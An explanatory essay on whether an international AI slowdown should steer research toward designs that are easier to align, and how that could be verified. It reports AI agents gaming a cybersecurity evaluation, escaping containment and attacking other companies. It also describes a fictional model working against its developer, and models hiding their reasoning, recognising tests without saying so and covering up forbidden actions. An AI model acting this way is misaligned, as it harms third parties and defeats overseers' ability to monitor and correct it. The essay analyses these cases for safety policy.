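# Channelling AI research toward designs that are easier to align: whether an international slowdown should attempt it, and how it could be verified

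## The proposal and the background it needs

An international AI slowdown is an agreement between governments to limit how fast AI systems become more capable, while letting some development continue. Under a halt, the parties would stop developing more capable general AI altogether. Governments have so far agreed to neither. Most slowdown proposals concern speed, and would limit how much computing power a developer may use or how capable a system may become by a given year.

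Under channelling, the restrictions also steer research toward kinds of AI that are easier to make safe and away from others. The idea came up in roughly this form in July 2026, during the online argument over Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a slowdown. One critic wanted governments to restrict research itself, as well as the data centres where companies train AI. Researchers would need a security clearance to learn advanced methods, and passing those methods on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and AI researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. These measures would slow research and, as far as possible, steer what remained toward designs that are easier to align.

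The critic expected most of the benefit to come from the slowdown. The critic gave only half a sentence to steering research toward designs that are easier to align, and didn't specify which designs to favour, who would choose them, or how an inspector would recognise a breach. Steering is still the more unusual part of the proposal, and it takes some background to understand.

### What alignment is, and why nobody has solved it

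Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. In ordinary software, programmers write the intended behavior into the code line by line, and when a program misbehaves, somebody can usually find the faulty line. The leading AI systems are trained instead. Developers set up a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, and train it to predict enormous quantities of text. Then they give it tasks and adjust the weights to make behavior that scored well more likely. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, and many different dispositions could have produced the same training scores, including some that nobody would want.

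On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of the closed system where it was testing them. They got onto the internet and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They pursued the score itself rather than what OpenAI meant it to measure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

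The problem may well get harder as AI improves. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, gives several reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). More capable systems act more independently and would be better at scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. They also have more options that their training never covered, and they may draw odd general lessons from that training. Alexander considers current systems slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work out of. If he is right about the trend, though, good behaviour from today's models is only weak evidence about much stronger ones.

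Alignability here means how easy it is to make a design reliably do what its developers intend, and to show that it does. Being able to show this matters a good deal between rival states, because a Chinese regulator has no particular reason to take OpenAI's word. Even a system that behaves perfectly would be a poor candidate for a treaty to favour if outsiders had no way to confirm its behaviour.

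### Chips, data and algorithms

AI progress has three main inputs: chips, data and algorithms. Chips are the specialised processors that do the arithmetic, both when developers train a model and when people use it. Data is the text, images and, increasingly, automatically marked practice tasks that the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods that determine how the chips turn data into a working system. Algorithmic progress is the gain in capability from better methods rather than from more chips or data.

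For channelling, a design is an AI system's architecture together with its training method. The architecture is the set of parts in the network and the way information passes between them. Most leading language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. The training method covers what the model learns to predict, which behaviour earns a reward, and the order in which these steps happen. Two designs can perform equally well on the same chips but differ greatly in how far a person can follow their workings. For example, one might reason in written English before it answers, while another does the same reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. An agreement based only on chip counts would treat these two designs the same way.

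Negotiators have good reasons to start with chips all the same. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can design the advanced ones, and only a few factories can make them. The big data centres are hard to hide, since some of them use the output of entire power plants. But a limit on chips leaves algorithmic progress free, and a little arithmetic shows why this matters. Researchers often think in terms of effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

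effective compute = computation × algorithmic efficiency

A chip agreement limits the first factor but not the second. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After ten years, the same result takes about a thousandth of the computation, so a training run that once needed 100,000 chips needs about 100. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips, but 100 would fit into a few racks in a university basement. Alexander counts this among the main threats to any deal, because parties that distrust each other can no longer rely on an agreement once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI and anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

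The arithmetic assumes that an improvement helps a small user as much as a large one, and people disagree about how often this is true. A new architecture or a better rule for adjusting the weights is easy to describe and copy, but a huge library of practice tasks or a method tuned to one type of chip is not, and some methods help only at very large scale. If most progress comes from improvements that are hard to copy or need large scale, chip limits will work considerably better than the calculation suggests. The July critic instead feared that the research community would find and publish a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm, one that could make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Past progress is not a very good guide to how likely that is, because such an algorithm would break with past methods. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously will want some control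 over research, whatever they think of chip limits.

### Plan A

Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its launch on 9 July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training AI there under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it, at about the level of top human experts, and put the resulting systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. To decide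 which research to permit, the two countries let each other see all of it and then negotiate over whatever worries either side. Their general rule is to ban the unsafe kinds of AI and allow the safe ones. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* treats this openness as the plan's main mechanism.

Plan A already contains some channelling. The regulators in the scenario ban what they judge unsafe and try to get most of the improvement in AI from additional computing power. Where methods do improve, the regulators prefer improvements that are hard to copy. This is also channelling, but its purpose is to keep useful ideas away from covert projects, which are AI programmes hidden from the other parties. It does not select for alignability, and a method could easily be both hard to copy and hard to align. The critic's complaint that Plan A does nothing to slow dangerous research was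 therefore overstated. Plan A does lack the measure the critic thought strongest, punishment for spreading knowledge. It leans toward publishing research instead, although the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would still keep the models' weights from leaking.

Alexander prefers 2040 to 2080 because he thinks delay has dangers of its own. One is that agreements decay. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another is that some chips will go undetected. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and Alexander assumes that each side will secretly use any chips it has kept hidden. The project calculates that a hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence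 explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

That last figure must depend heavily on how fast methods improve. At the illustrative rate above, the computation needed halves every year, so it falls 64-fold in six years. The hidden chips are 1.5 per cent of the original stock, or about one part in 67, so after about six years they could do what the whole stock could do at the start. Slower improvement would lengthen the covert project, and a breakthrough could shorten it drastically. Even a plan that relies mainly on controlling chips therefore needs some control over research, and the disagreement is about how strict that control should be. Alexander thinks a few easy measures would slow the spread of capable methods, but that stopping it entirely could take interventions that look authoritarian.

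Others would rather stop research toward more capable AI than channel it. The AI Futures Project itself describes a longer shutdown, called Plan S, as a serious alternative, and supporters of a halt have drafted a treaty. They see channelling as at best a second choice, because it assumes that some such research should continue.

### Where the politics stands

Political interest in slowing AI grew quickly in the second half of 2026, but very little of it concerns AI designs. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that every company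 and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now.

The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon asked for more. In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all the frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

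The most detailed plan from inside the industry came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause but announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

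His essay starts from a premise that any supporter of channelling would share: the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, not only on whether they build it. Yet none of his principles would have a government prefer one architecture or training method to another. The closest is the power to block risky training, which a regulator could use against a design it thought dangerous. After a few such decisions, developers would presumably start to avoid similar designs.

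It is doubtful that Congress will act on any of this. Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his own company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Republicans have done little, following President Trump, who dismissed calls for regulation. The Democrats take over both houses in January 2027 and could push a bill through, as Stanton notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), but the White House may well resist.

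The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are in talks. The heading of the Atlantic Council's September analysis, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), also advised readers not to count the two leaders out, which was about right. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Neither step commits either country to any limits. As of early December 2026, no international agreement to slow AI is in force. A channelling agreement would require more of the parties than a slowdown does, because they would have to agree on a view about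 the technology itself.

### Three separate questions

Channelling raises at least three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

One question is whether governments should try to channel research at all. People who expect every path to more capable AI to end badly will see little point in choosing among them. The choice matters more to those who expect the agreement to collapse after ten years, because the race would resume with whatever designs the industry had developed by then.

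Even if channelling is a good idea in principle, it is unclear whether anyone can tell which designs to favour. Regulators would have to judge a design before developers had built it at full scale, and the behaviour they worry about may appear only at full scale. A mistake could leave the world worse off than a plain slowdown would, because the regime would have pushed talent and money into the wrong design and away from the alternatives, and its official approval would have given people false confidence that the design was safe.

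The parties would also need a way to check that others comply. Inspectors can detect a large data centre by its power supply, but a training method can fit into a few pages of text, and researchers can try out many such methods on equipment too small for a chip agreement to cover. To enforce a rule about designs, inspectors would have to find out what researchers are working on by reading their code and talking to them. Laboratories have commercial reasons to resist that, and governments have military ones.

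## Why channel research instead of only slowing it

A slowdown gives researchers more time to work on alignment. Supporters of channelling want the agreement to influence what they spend that time on as well. Their argument comes down to three claims and a conclusion:

- Designs that reach the same level of capability can differ greatly in alignability.
- Companies that compete freely choose designs for capability and cost, and alignability has little influence on the choice.
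- A slowdown lasts for a limited time, and some designs may be so hard to align that no realistic delay would be long enough.
- An agreement that moves research toward an easier design is therefore more likely to succeed than an equally long one that leaves the choice to the companies.

The value of channelling research depends on how much designs differ in the effort needed to align them. If every design capable of expert-level work took roughly the same effort, governments would gain nothing by choosing among them. Designs probably do differ, since people can follow a model's reasoning far more easily when it is in English than when it is in internal numbers, but nobody has measured how many years of work the easier designs would save.

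Competition does reward some kinds of reliability, because customers dislike an AI that ignores instructions or deletes their files. It gives companies much less reason to show that a system has no hidden aims, because customers can't see the difference and a disaster would hurt everyone, including people who hadn't bought the product. Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that once safety matters more to companies than racing, they will have no reason to rush toward reasoning that people cannot read. If so, a slowdown would do some channelling even without rules about designs. He is probably right about the rush, but under Plan A companies would still be selling to the same customers under a shared limit on capability, and each would have a reason to want an unreadable design if it were cheaper to run.

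Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. He is much less sure about decades, mainly because governments cannot easily monitor algorithmic research. He cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading project stopped, a project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow under an agreement, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, if alignment is hard, negotiators probably can't rely on extending the treaty by another decade to solve it.

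For some designs, extra time might not help at all. If nobody can tell how a system reaches its decisions, researchers could record twenty years of good behaviour and still not know what it would do in a new situation.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general principle in *Existential Risks* (2002) and called it differential technological development. He thought that governments could rarely stop a commercially valuable technology permanently, but that they could affect how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He thought they should therefore delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the rest. In biotechnology, for example, they would try to develop vaccines and sensors before new weapons. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered the principle as an alternative to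 slowing technology as a whole. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Differential technological development*, he again recommends attending to "the relative speed with which different technologies are developed".

Channelling applies the principle within a single technology. In one respect, this makes it easier to accept than giving up a weapon outright, because a country that switches from one AI design to another may keep most of the benefits if both can do the same jobs.

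Sorting technologies into safe and dangerous is difficult, though. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI would put it on that list today. Nielsen also shows that informed people disagree about missile shields, brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering, and that each side finds its own answer obvious. He suggests that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds should regularly reconsider any such classification, which a treaty that permanently named a favoured design would not allow.

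Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, treats steering as one way of slowing down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts three things as slowing dangerous AI: reducing the overall speed of progress, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting particular categories of work until people can be confident in their safety. Grace suggests, for example, moving money from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them. Grace also mentions the biologists who organised a moratorium on early genetic engineering and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. They restricted parts of a field while the rest continued, which is roughly what a channelling agreement would have to do, although they did not have to do it between rival military powers.

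The clearest example of channelling in practice is fictional. In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a company called OpenBrain discovers that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 reasons in internal numbers that its overseers can't follow. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which has to think in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, as *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* makes clear, but the overseers can control it because they can read its reasoning, and they use it to research better successors. This slows OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 could accelerate AI research 70-fold and Safer-1 manages only 20-fold.

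The scenario is explicitly not a recommendation of this course, and it proves nothing about real systems. But it does make the argument for channelling more precise. A favoured design need not produce an aligned AI at the first attempt, and it may be enough if people can safely get alignment research from it. The 3.5-fold loss of speed in the story would still be a lot to ask of a company whose rival is two months behind.

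### A worked example

Suppose that a slowdown allows time for ten units of alignment work. The current design needs 14 units, and an alternative that the regulators favour needs eight. With a plain slowdown, researchers stay with the current design and end up four units short. With channelling, they finish the alternative and have two units left over. Finishing the current design without channelling would require a slowdown 40 per cent longer.

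Now suppose the regulators chose badly, and the design they favour really needs 16 units, which leaves the researchers six units short. On these numbers a plain slowdown would also have failed, so the mistake does little harm beyond creating false confidence. The harm is much greater if the current design would have needed only nine units, because then the regulators have steered everyone away from a design that would have worked.

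They might do better to try several designs. Say there are four candidates, each with a 20 per cent chance of proving easy, and a cheap trial is enough to find out. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. Betting everything on some other single design pays only if the regulators are more than 59 per cent confident in it, which is a lot to ask before anyone has built it at scale. Even then they would do better to include it in the search if they can. A 60 per cent favourite tested alongside three of the 20 per cent candidates gives almost an 80 per cent chance that something works.

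Committing early to one design could be justified if testing candidates takes too many resources. An easy design needs eight of the ten available units, which leaves two for the search. If each trial takes half a unit, the researchers can test all four candidates. If each takes one unit, they can test only two, the chance of success drops to 36 per cent, and a single design in which the regulators have 40 per cent confidence becomes the better bet. The candidates' chances of success may also not be independent. All four might share a training method that teaches systems to deceive their graders, and then testing four would be little better than testing one.

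Unless trials turn out to be very expensive, this favours modest channelling at first. Regulators would restrict the designs that look clearly worse and keep research going on several others. They would concentrate money and talent on one design only after trials gave them reason to.

### The rival positions

People who want a full halt doubt that any available design is good enough. The July critic, one of them, called for a blanket ban on creating new models in the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. The critic put the probability of extinction, or at least of losing any real control over the future, at 98 per cent if the leading laboratories carry on much as they have. Someone with that view will see little value in choosing among the laboratories' designs. A halt is also simpler to write down and police, because inspectors don't have to distinguish permitted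 experiments from forbidden ones. Another participant in the discussion wanted to use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to wiser people. A defender of Plan A replied that substantially raising the whole world's intelligence was very unlikely even in sixty years.

Unless a halt is permanent, it only postpones the choice of design, because whoever lifts it will have to decide what to build first. Carlsmith also points out that plans consisting only of a halt leave open how anyone would do alignment research on actual AI systems in the meantime, or approve a system that had become safe enough.

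The case for a plain slowdown starts from the belief, as Axios summarised it, that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. Carlsmith uses a simple model to estimate how much delay is worthwhile. An average person has about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying each year, and he assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

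This model can also support channelling. The case for each year of delay depends on how fast the risk falls during that year, and it would presumably fall faster with a design that is easier to align. But supporters of a plain slowdown reasonably worry about who would choose the design. Companies that try different designs and discard the ones that fail may find a better one than a committee of American and Chinese officials would. This argument is strongest if the slowdown removes most of the pressure to cut corners.

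A third group would limit chips and let research on algorithms continue. One participant in the July discussion calls this "Plan A*" and thinks that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. It avoids having to police ideas, and it may also slow algorithmic research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this connection using the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, a measure from the evaluation group METR. In their model, investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress, and task length grows in proportion to growth in computing power. They describe their experimental support as limited. The model also assumes that software can't improve itself in a runaway without more chips, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

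Limiting chips may push developers toward designs that are harder to align. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares two ways of letting capability rise slowly. If chips are plentiful but methods are frozen, developers can run huge models whose reasoning people can read. If chips are scarce but methods can still improve, developers have reason to build smaller, more efficient models that reason in internal numbers instead of text. Davidson thinks freezing methods is probably safer for alignment and calls the difference "a big deal". He still leans toward starting with chip limits, because they leave less idle hardware for a race if the agreement fails.

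If Davidson is right about that trade-off, any slowdown favours some designs over others. Even a treaty that covers only chips would channel research, possibly toward designs that are harder to oversee, so its negotiators have good reason to consider which designs it would favour.

The critic valued delay well above steering, and thought that regulating research in complicated ways while letting it continue would do little to lower the risk of extinction. Yet the critic was content for a few independent theorists to carry on, along with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory of alignment. The critic wanted to impede OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and said that scarce chips would hurt only these laboratories because the theorists hardly need computing power. This is a form of channelling, but it steers research away from everything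 the industry builds and does not help a regulator choose among the industry's designs.

### A new kind of AI from small experiments

Much of the disagreement about chips comes from a prediction by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the critic cites. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that large language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually find a quite different learning algorithm that does. He bases this on the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning system whose plan fits into a small genome. People with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm must exist, though nobody yet knows how it works.

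He guesses that one consumer graphics chip would be enough to train such an AI to human level from scratch, and that once the approach did anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. By his estimate, tens of thousands of people could then build one. On this view, the dangerous research is happening now among people who experiment with small models and publish their results, and inspectors at giant data centres would miss it.

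Byrnes gives the critic a reason to control research, but also a reason to be nervous about channelling it. He expects the new kind of AI to be much harder to align than language models and more prone to scheming. A campaign against language models could push researchers toward it. He says almost everyone he can think of who works on replacing language models already describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability", and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it. A regime that rewarded alignable designs would attract applications from these researchers. Byrnes considers regulation of small-model research too unlikely to be worth discussing.

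The usual reply is that progress has not worked this way. A participant in the July discussion estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. On this view, a small laboratory gains little from a clever idea unless it has a great many chips. Similarly, according to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, there have been few sudden architectural improvements that work with far less computing power than the leaders use.

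Both points are fair, but they describe the past of one family of methods. The participant gave no derivation for the 90 per cent, and even if it is accurate, Byrnes is predicting a break with that history. Rarity is some evidence against him, since many able people have looked for better algorithms, but it isn't conclusive because a single success would be enough. The reply also doesn't distinguish between where researchers find an idea and where they can use it. A method that is useful only in a giant data centre may still have begun as an experiment on a few chips. Chip limits would handle such a method quite well, because whoever found it would still need the data centre, but they would fail against an algorithm of the sort Byrnes describes, which takes few chips to find or to use.

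Byrnes expected language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI only in the way earlier software tools had. But one commenter on Davidson's essay thinks the models may already have enough technical skill to design a better successor. If the commenter is right and Byrnes's algorithm exists, a slowdown that lets researchers keep using today's models may not delay the algorithm's discovery much.

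### If the agreement collapses

If the treaty fails after ten years of successful channelling, the ban on the faster design lapses with it. A government that believes its rival is already switching back will feel it has to do the same, and the favoured design may be abandoned. Anyone who supports channelling because agreements don't last has to answer this objection.

In the earlier example, a plain slowdown that ended after ten units of work left the current design four units short. Under channelling, researchers spent eight units finishing the easier design and had two left for the old one. If half of what they learned from the easier design also applies to the old one, that adds four units, and the old design still needs eight more. So if everyone goes back to the old design, channelling leaves them further from safety than a plain slowdown would have. If they stay with the easier design,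 the work it needs is already done. The case for channelling therefore depends heavily on how many developers would stay.

Researchers would still have what they had learned, including any tests and methods that work on several designs. Companies would still have products, staff and perhaps chips adapted to the favoured design, which might also have become more efficient than the neglected one. Suppose methods for the favoured design improved at a quarter of the rate in Ho and colleagues' estimate, halving the computation needed every 32 months. After ten years, the design would need about a thirteenth of the computation it needed at the start. If none of the improvements carried over to the neglected design, a developer who returned to it would give up that whole advantage. If half of the halvings carried over, the advantage would be less than fourfold, and a determined government might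 well accept the loss.

The most valuable thing to survive the agreement would be a working system that people had good reason to trust. Its owners could use it to work on the remaining alignment problems or to defend against whatever a less careful rival built, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1 and its successors in AI 2027. Having such a system is a better answer to the objection than hoping that nobody switches. But the agreement would have to last long enough to build one. If the treaty in the example failed after five units of work, even the easier design would be three units short of a system people could trust.

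If the deal broke down, the bans, the inspections and the assurance that a rival was also holding back would all end, but knowledge of the forbidden designs would remain and could make the next race worse. Davidson notes that under Plan A companies publish new algorithms before governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could use all the banned techniques almost at once. It would also have far more chips. Davidson estimates that the world's stock would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, so one that began in 2040 would run roughly 600 times as fast. A reader objected that some experiments take a week however many chips one has, so the true figure is surely lower, but it is hard to dispute that more chips would make the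 explosion faster.

Under Plan A, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, each side would hold kill switches for the computing power that the other had added since the deal, and would use them if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, because the exchange would wreck much of its own economy. Shutting off chips also wouldn't erase what researchers know about dangerous designs, and a regime that studies those designs closely enough to ban them well will leave behind a fairly good guide to building them.

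Carlsmith's advice about restraint suggests a way to limit the damage. He warns against picturing a single pause after which "the dam breaks" and the race resumes as before. He would rather have developers meet a safety standard at every new level of capability. Under channelling, developers would finish a modest system of the favoured design before starting on a stronger one, so that they have a trustworthy system to fall back on whenever the treaty ends. The prospect of the treaty ending also affects which design to favour. A design that needs nine units of work and runs nearly as fast as its rivals may be a better choice than one that needs eight and runs at a third of the speed, because developers are more likely to keep using it when nobody can make them.

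## Designs that are said to be easier to align

Regulators who want to favour alignable designs have to decide what makes a design alignable. People who propose safer kinds of AI usually have at least one of four properties in mind:

- People can read the system's reasoning.
- Researchers can understand its internals, meaning the calculations that produce its outputs.
- Developers can set its goals or leave them out.
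- Someone can prove that its behaviour stays within stated bounds.

A design can have one of these properties and lack the rest. A language model can write out its reasoning in clear English even though nobody can explain the billions of weights that produce the text. Researchers could trace every calculation in a small network and still find that it has a goal nobody wanted. A pure forecasting system might have no goals and still be as hard to understand as any other network. Engineers have proved that certain small networks never give particular kinds of bad advice, although they learned little about how the networks arrive at their advice.

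Readable reasoning and understandable internals help people notice problems but don't fix them. Building systems without goals would remove one cause of those problems, though a rival government might find it hard to confirm that a developer had done so. Proofs are the most convenient option for governments that distrust each other, since each can check them on its own computers, but they cover the narrowest range of behaviour.

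### Language models that reason in text

The leading language models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer or act. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and works out each new token from everything written so far. The network runs only a fixed number of steps for each token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and an overseer can read them too.

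Written steps make the reasoning readable but do nothing for the other three properties. Still, of the four families, only this one has produced systems at the frontier. Writing out the steps has so far increased capability, because it helps models solve hard problems. It would limit capability later if developers had to give up something more powerful to keep the text. Latent reasoning, which uses internal numbers instead of text, is appealing because it could carry more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a network that passed forward 5,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each could carry up to 80,000 bits, almost 5,000 times as much. That is only raw capacity, and nobody has shown a gain in ability of anything like that size.

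The main doubt about language models that reason in text is whether the reasoning that matters will stay in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a regulator approved this whole family of models, its main advantage could therefore still shrink from one release to the next.

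### Networks built to be interpretable

In an ordinary neural network, a single neuron (a small unit of calculation) typically helps represent many unrelated concepts, and each concept is spread across many neurons. Researchers who want to explain the network after training must first untangle these concepts. Some would rather train a network that is less tangled from the start.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything the model did not need for a given small task. One task was to close a quoted piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was simple enough to describe in a sentence: early neurons detect a quotation mark and whether it is single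 or double, and a later step looks back to the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A long slowdown could allow time to build some of the extra chips needed. The 100-fold growth in chips that Davidson expects by 2033 would cover the lower estimate and let a sparse network match an ordinary one trained with today's computation. But extra chips won't help if the circuits can't be understood at that size. Even if each circuit stayed clear, a model with millions of them might be too much for anyone to understand.

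Other researchers aim for less than a full explanation. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) controlled which weights each training example could change, so that chosen knowledge collected in one region of the network. They could then remove the knowledge by deleting that region, which would be useful for a dangerous capability such as designing viruses. With this modular approach, developers can see where a capability is located but not how it works. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that routes its calculations through a layer of concepts. Many of the concepts have human labels, and users can see which ones contributed to each word. The model is far larger than the sparse networks but offers a shallower understanding, because the calculations that activate each concept are as opaque as before.

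Meanwhile, efforts to explain ordinary networks after training have become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how a network works, by splitting it into understandable components and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult. Other work was also urgent, because AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what was happening inside a model when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained a year earlier.

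Translating a network's internal numbers into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of internal numbers in English, the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone, and training rewards a close match. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Training does not directly reward truthful or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on a misleading code. The researchers corroborated their main examples by other means. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for some of its monitors on deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable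 enough to be the main safeguard.

This somewhat strengthens the case for built-in interpretability, which rests entirely on the difficulty of explaining ordinary networks. But if translation keeps improving, regulators may get much of the same benefit from designs that companies already use, without a hundredfold penalty.

### Non-agentic predictors

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces misalignment to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Developers then reward the models for how their answers affect the people who grade them, which favours answers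 that steer people over answers that inform them.

The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer is 0.05. Ideally, the answer would equal the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by combining starting assumptions with all the data.

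Before training, software records direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems in the data as facts. It records nearly everything else as communication acts, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true. The Predictor then has to account for these records. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations, which must always include the possibility that the claim is true. To explain why people said something, the Predictor therefore has to estimate whether the claim is true, even in subjects such as politics where the data contains hardly any certified facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the distinction between what is true and what people say will carry over from mathematics and science to those subjects, and they acknowledge that experiments still have to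 test this. They specify what the sorting software must achieve but have not supplied a finished algorithm.

The most important rule in training the Predictor is never to reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that a system rewarded for its future accuracy might lie today to get more computing power later, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. The Predictor therefore learns only from a fixed set of past data, and developers may not even choose between two versions by which did better in use. This property, called consequence invariance, rules out the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for what it achieves.

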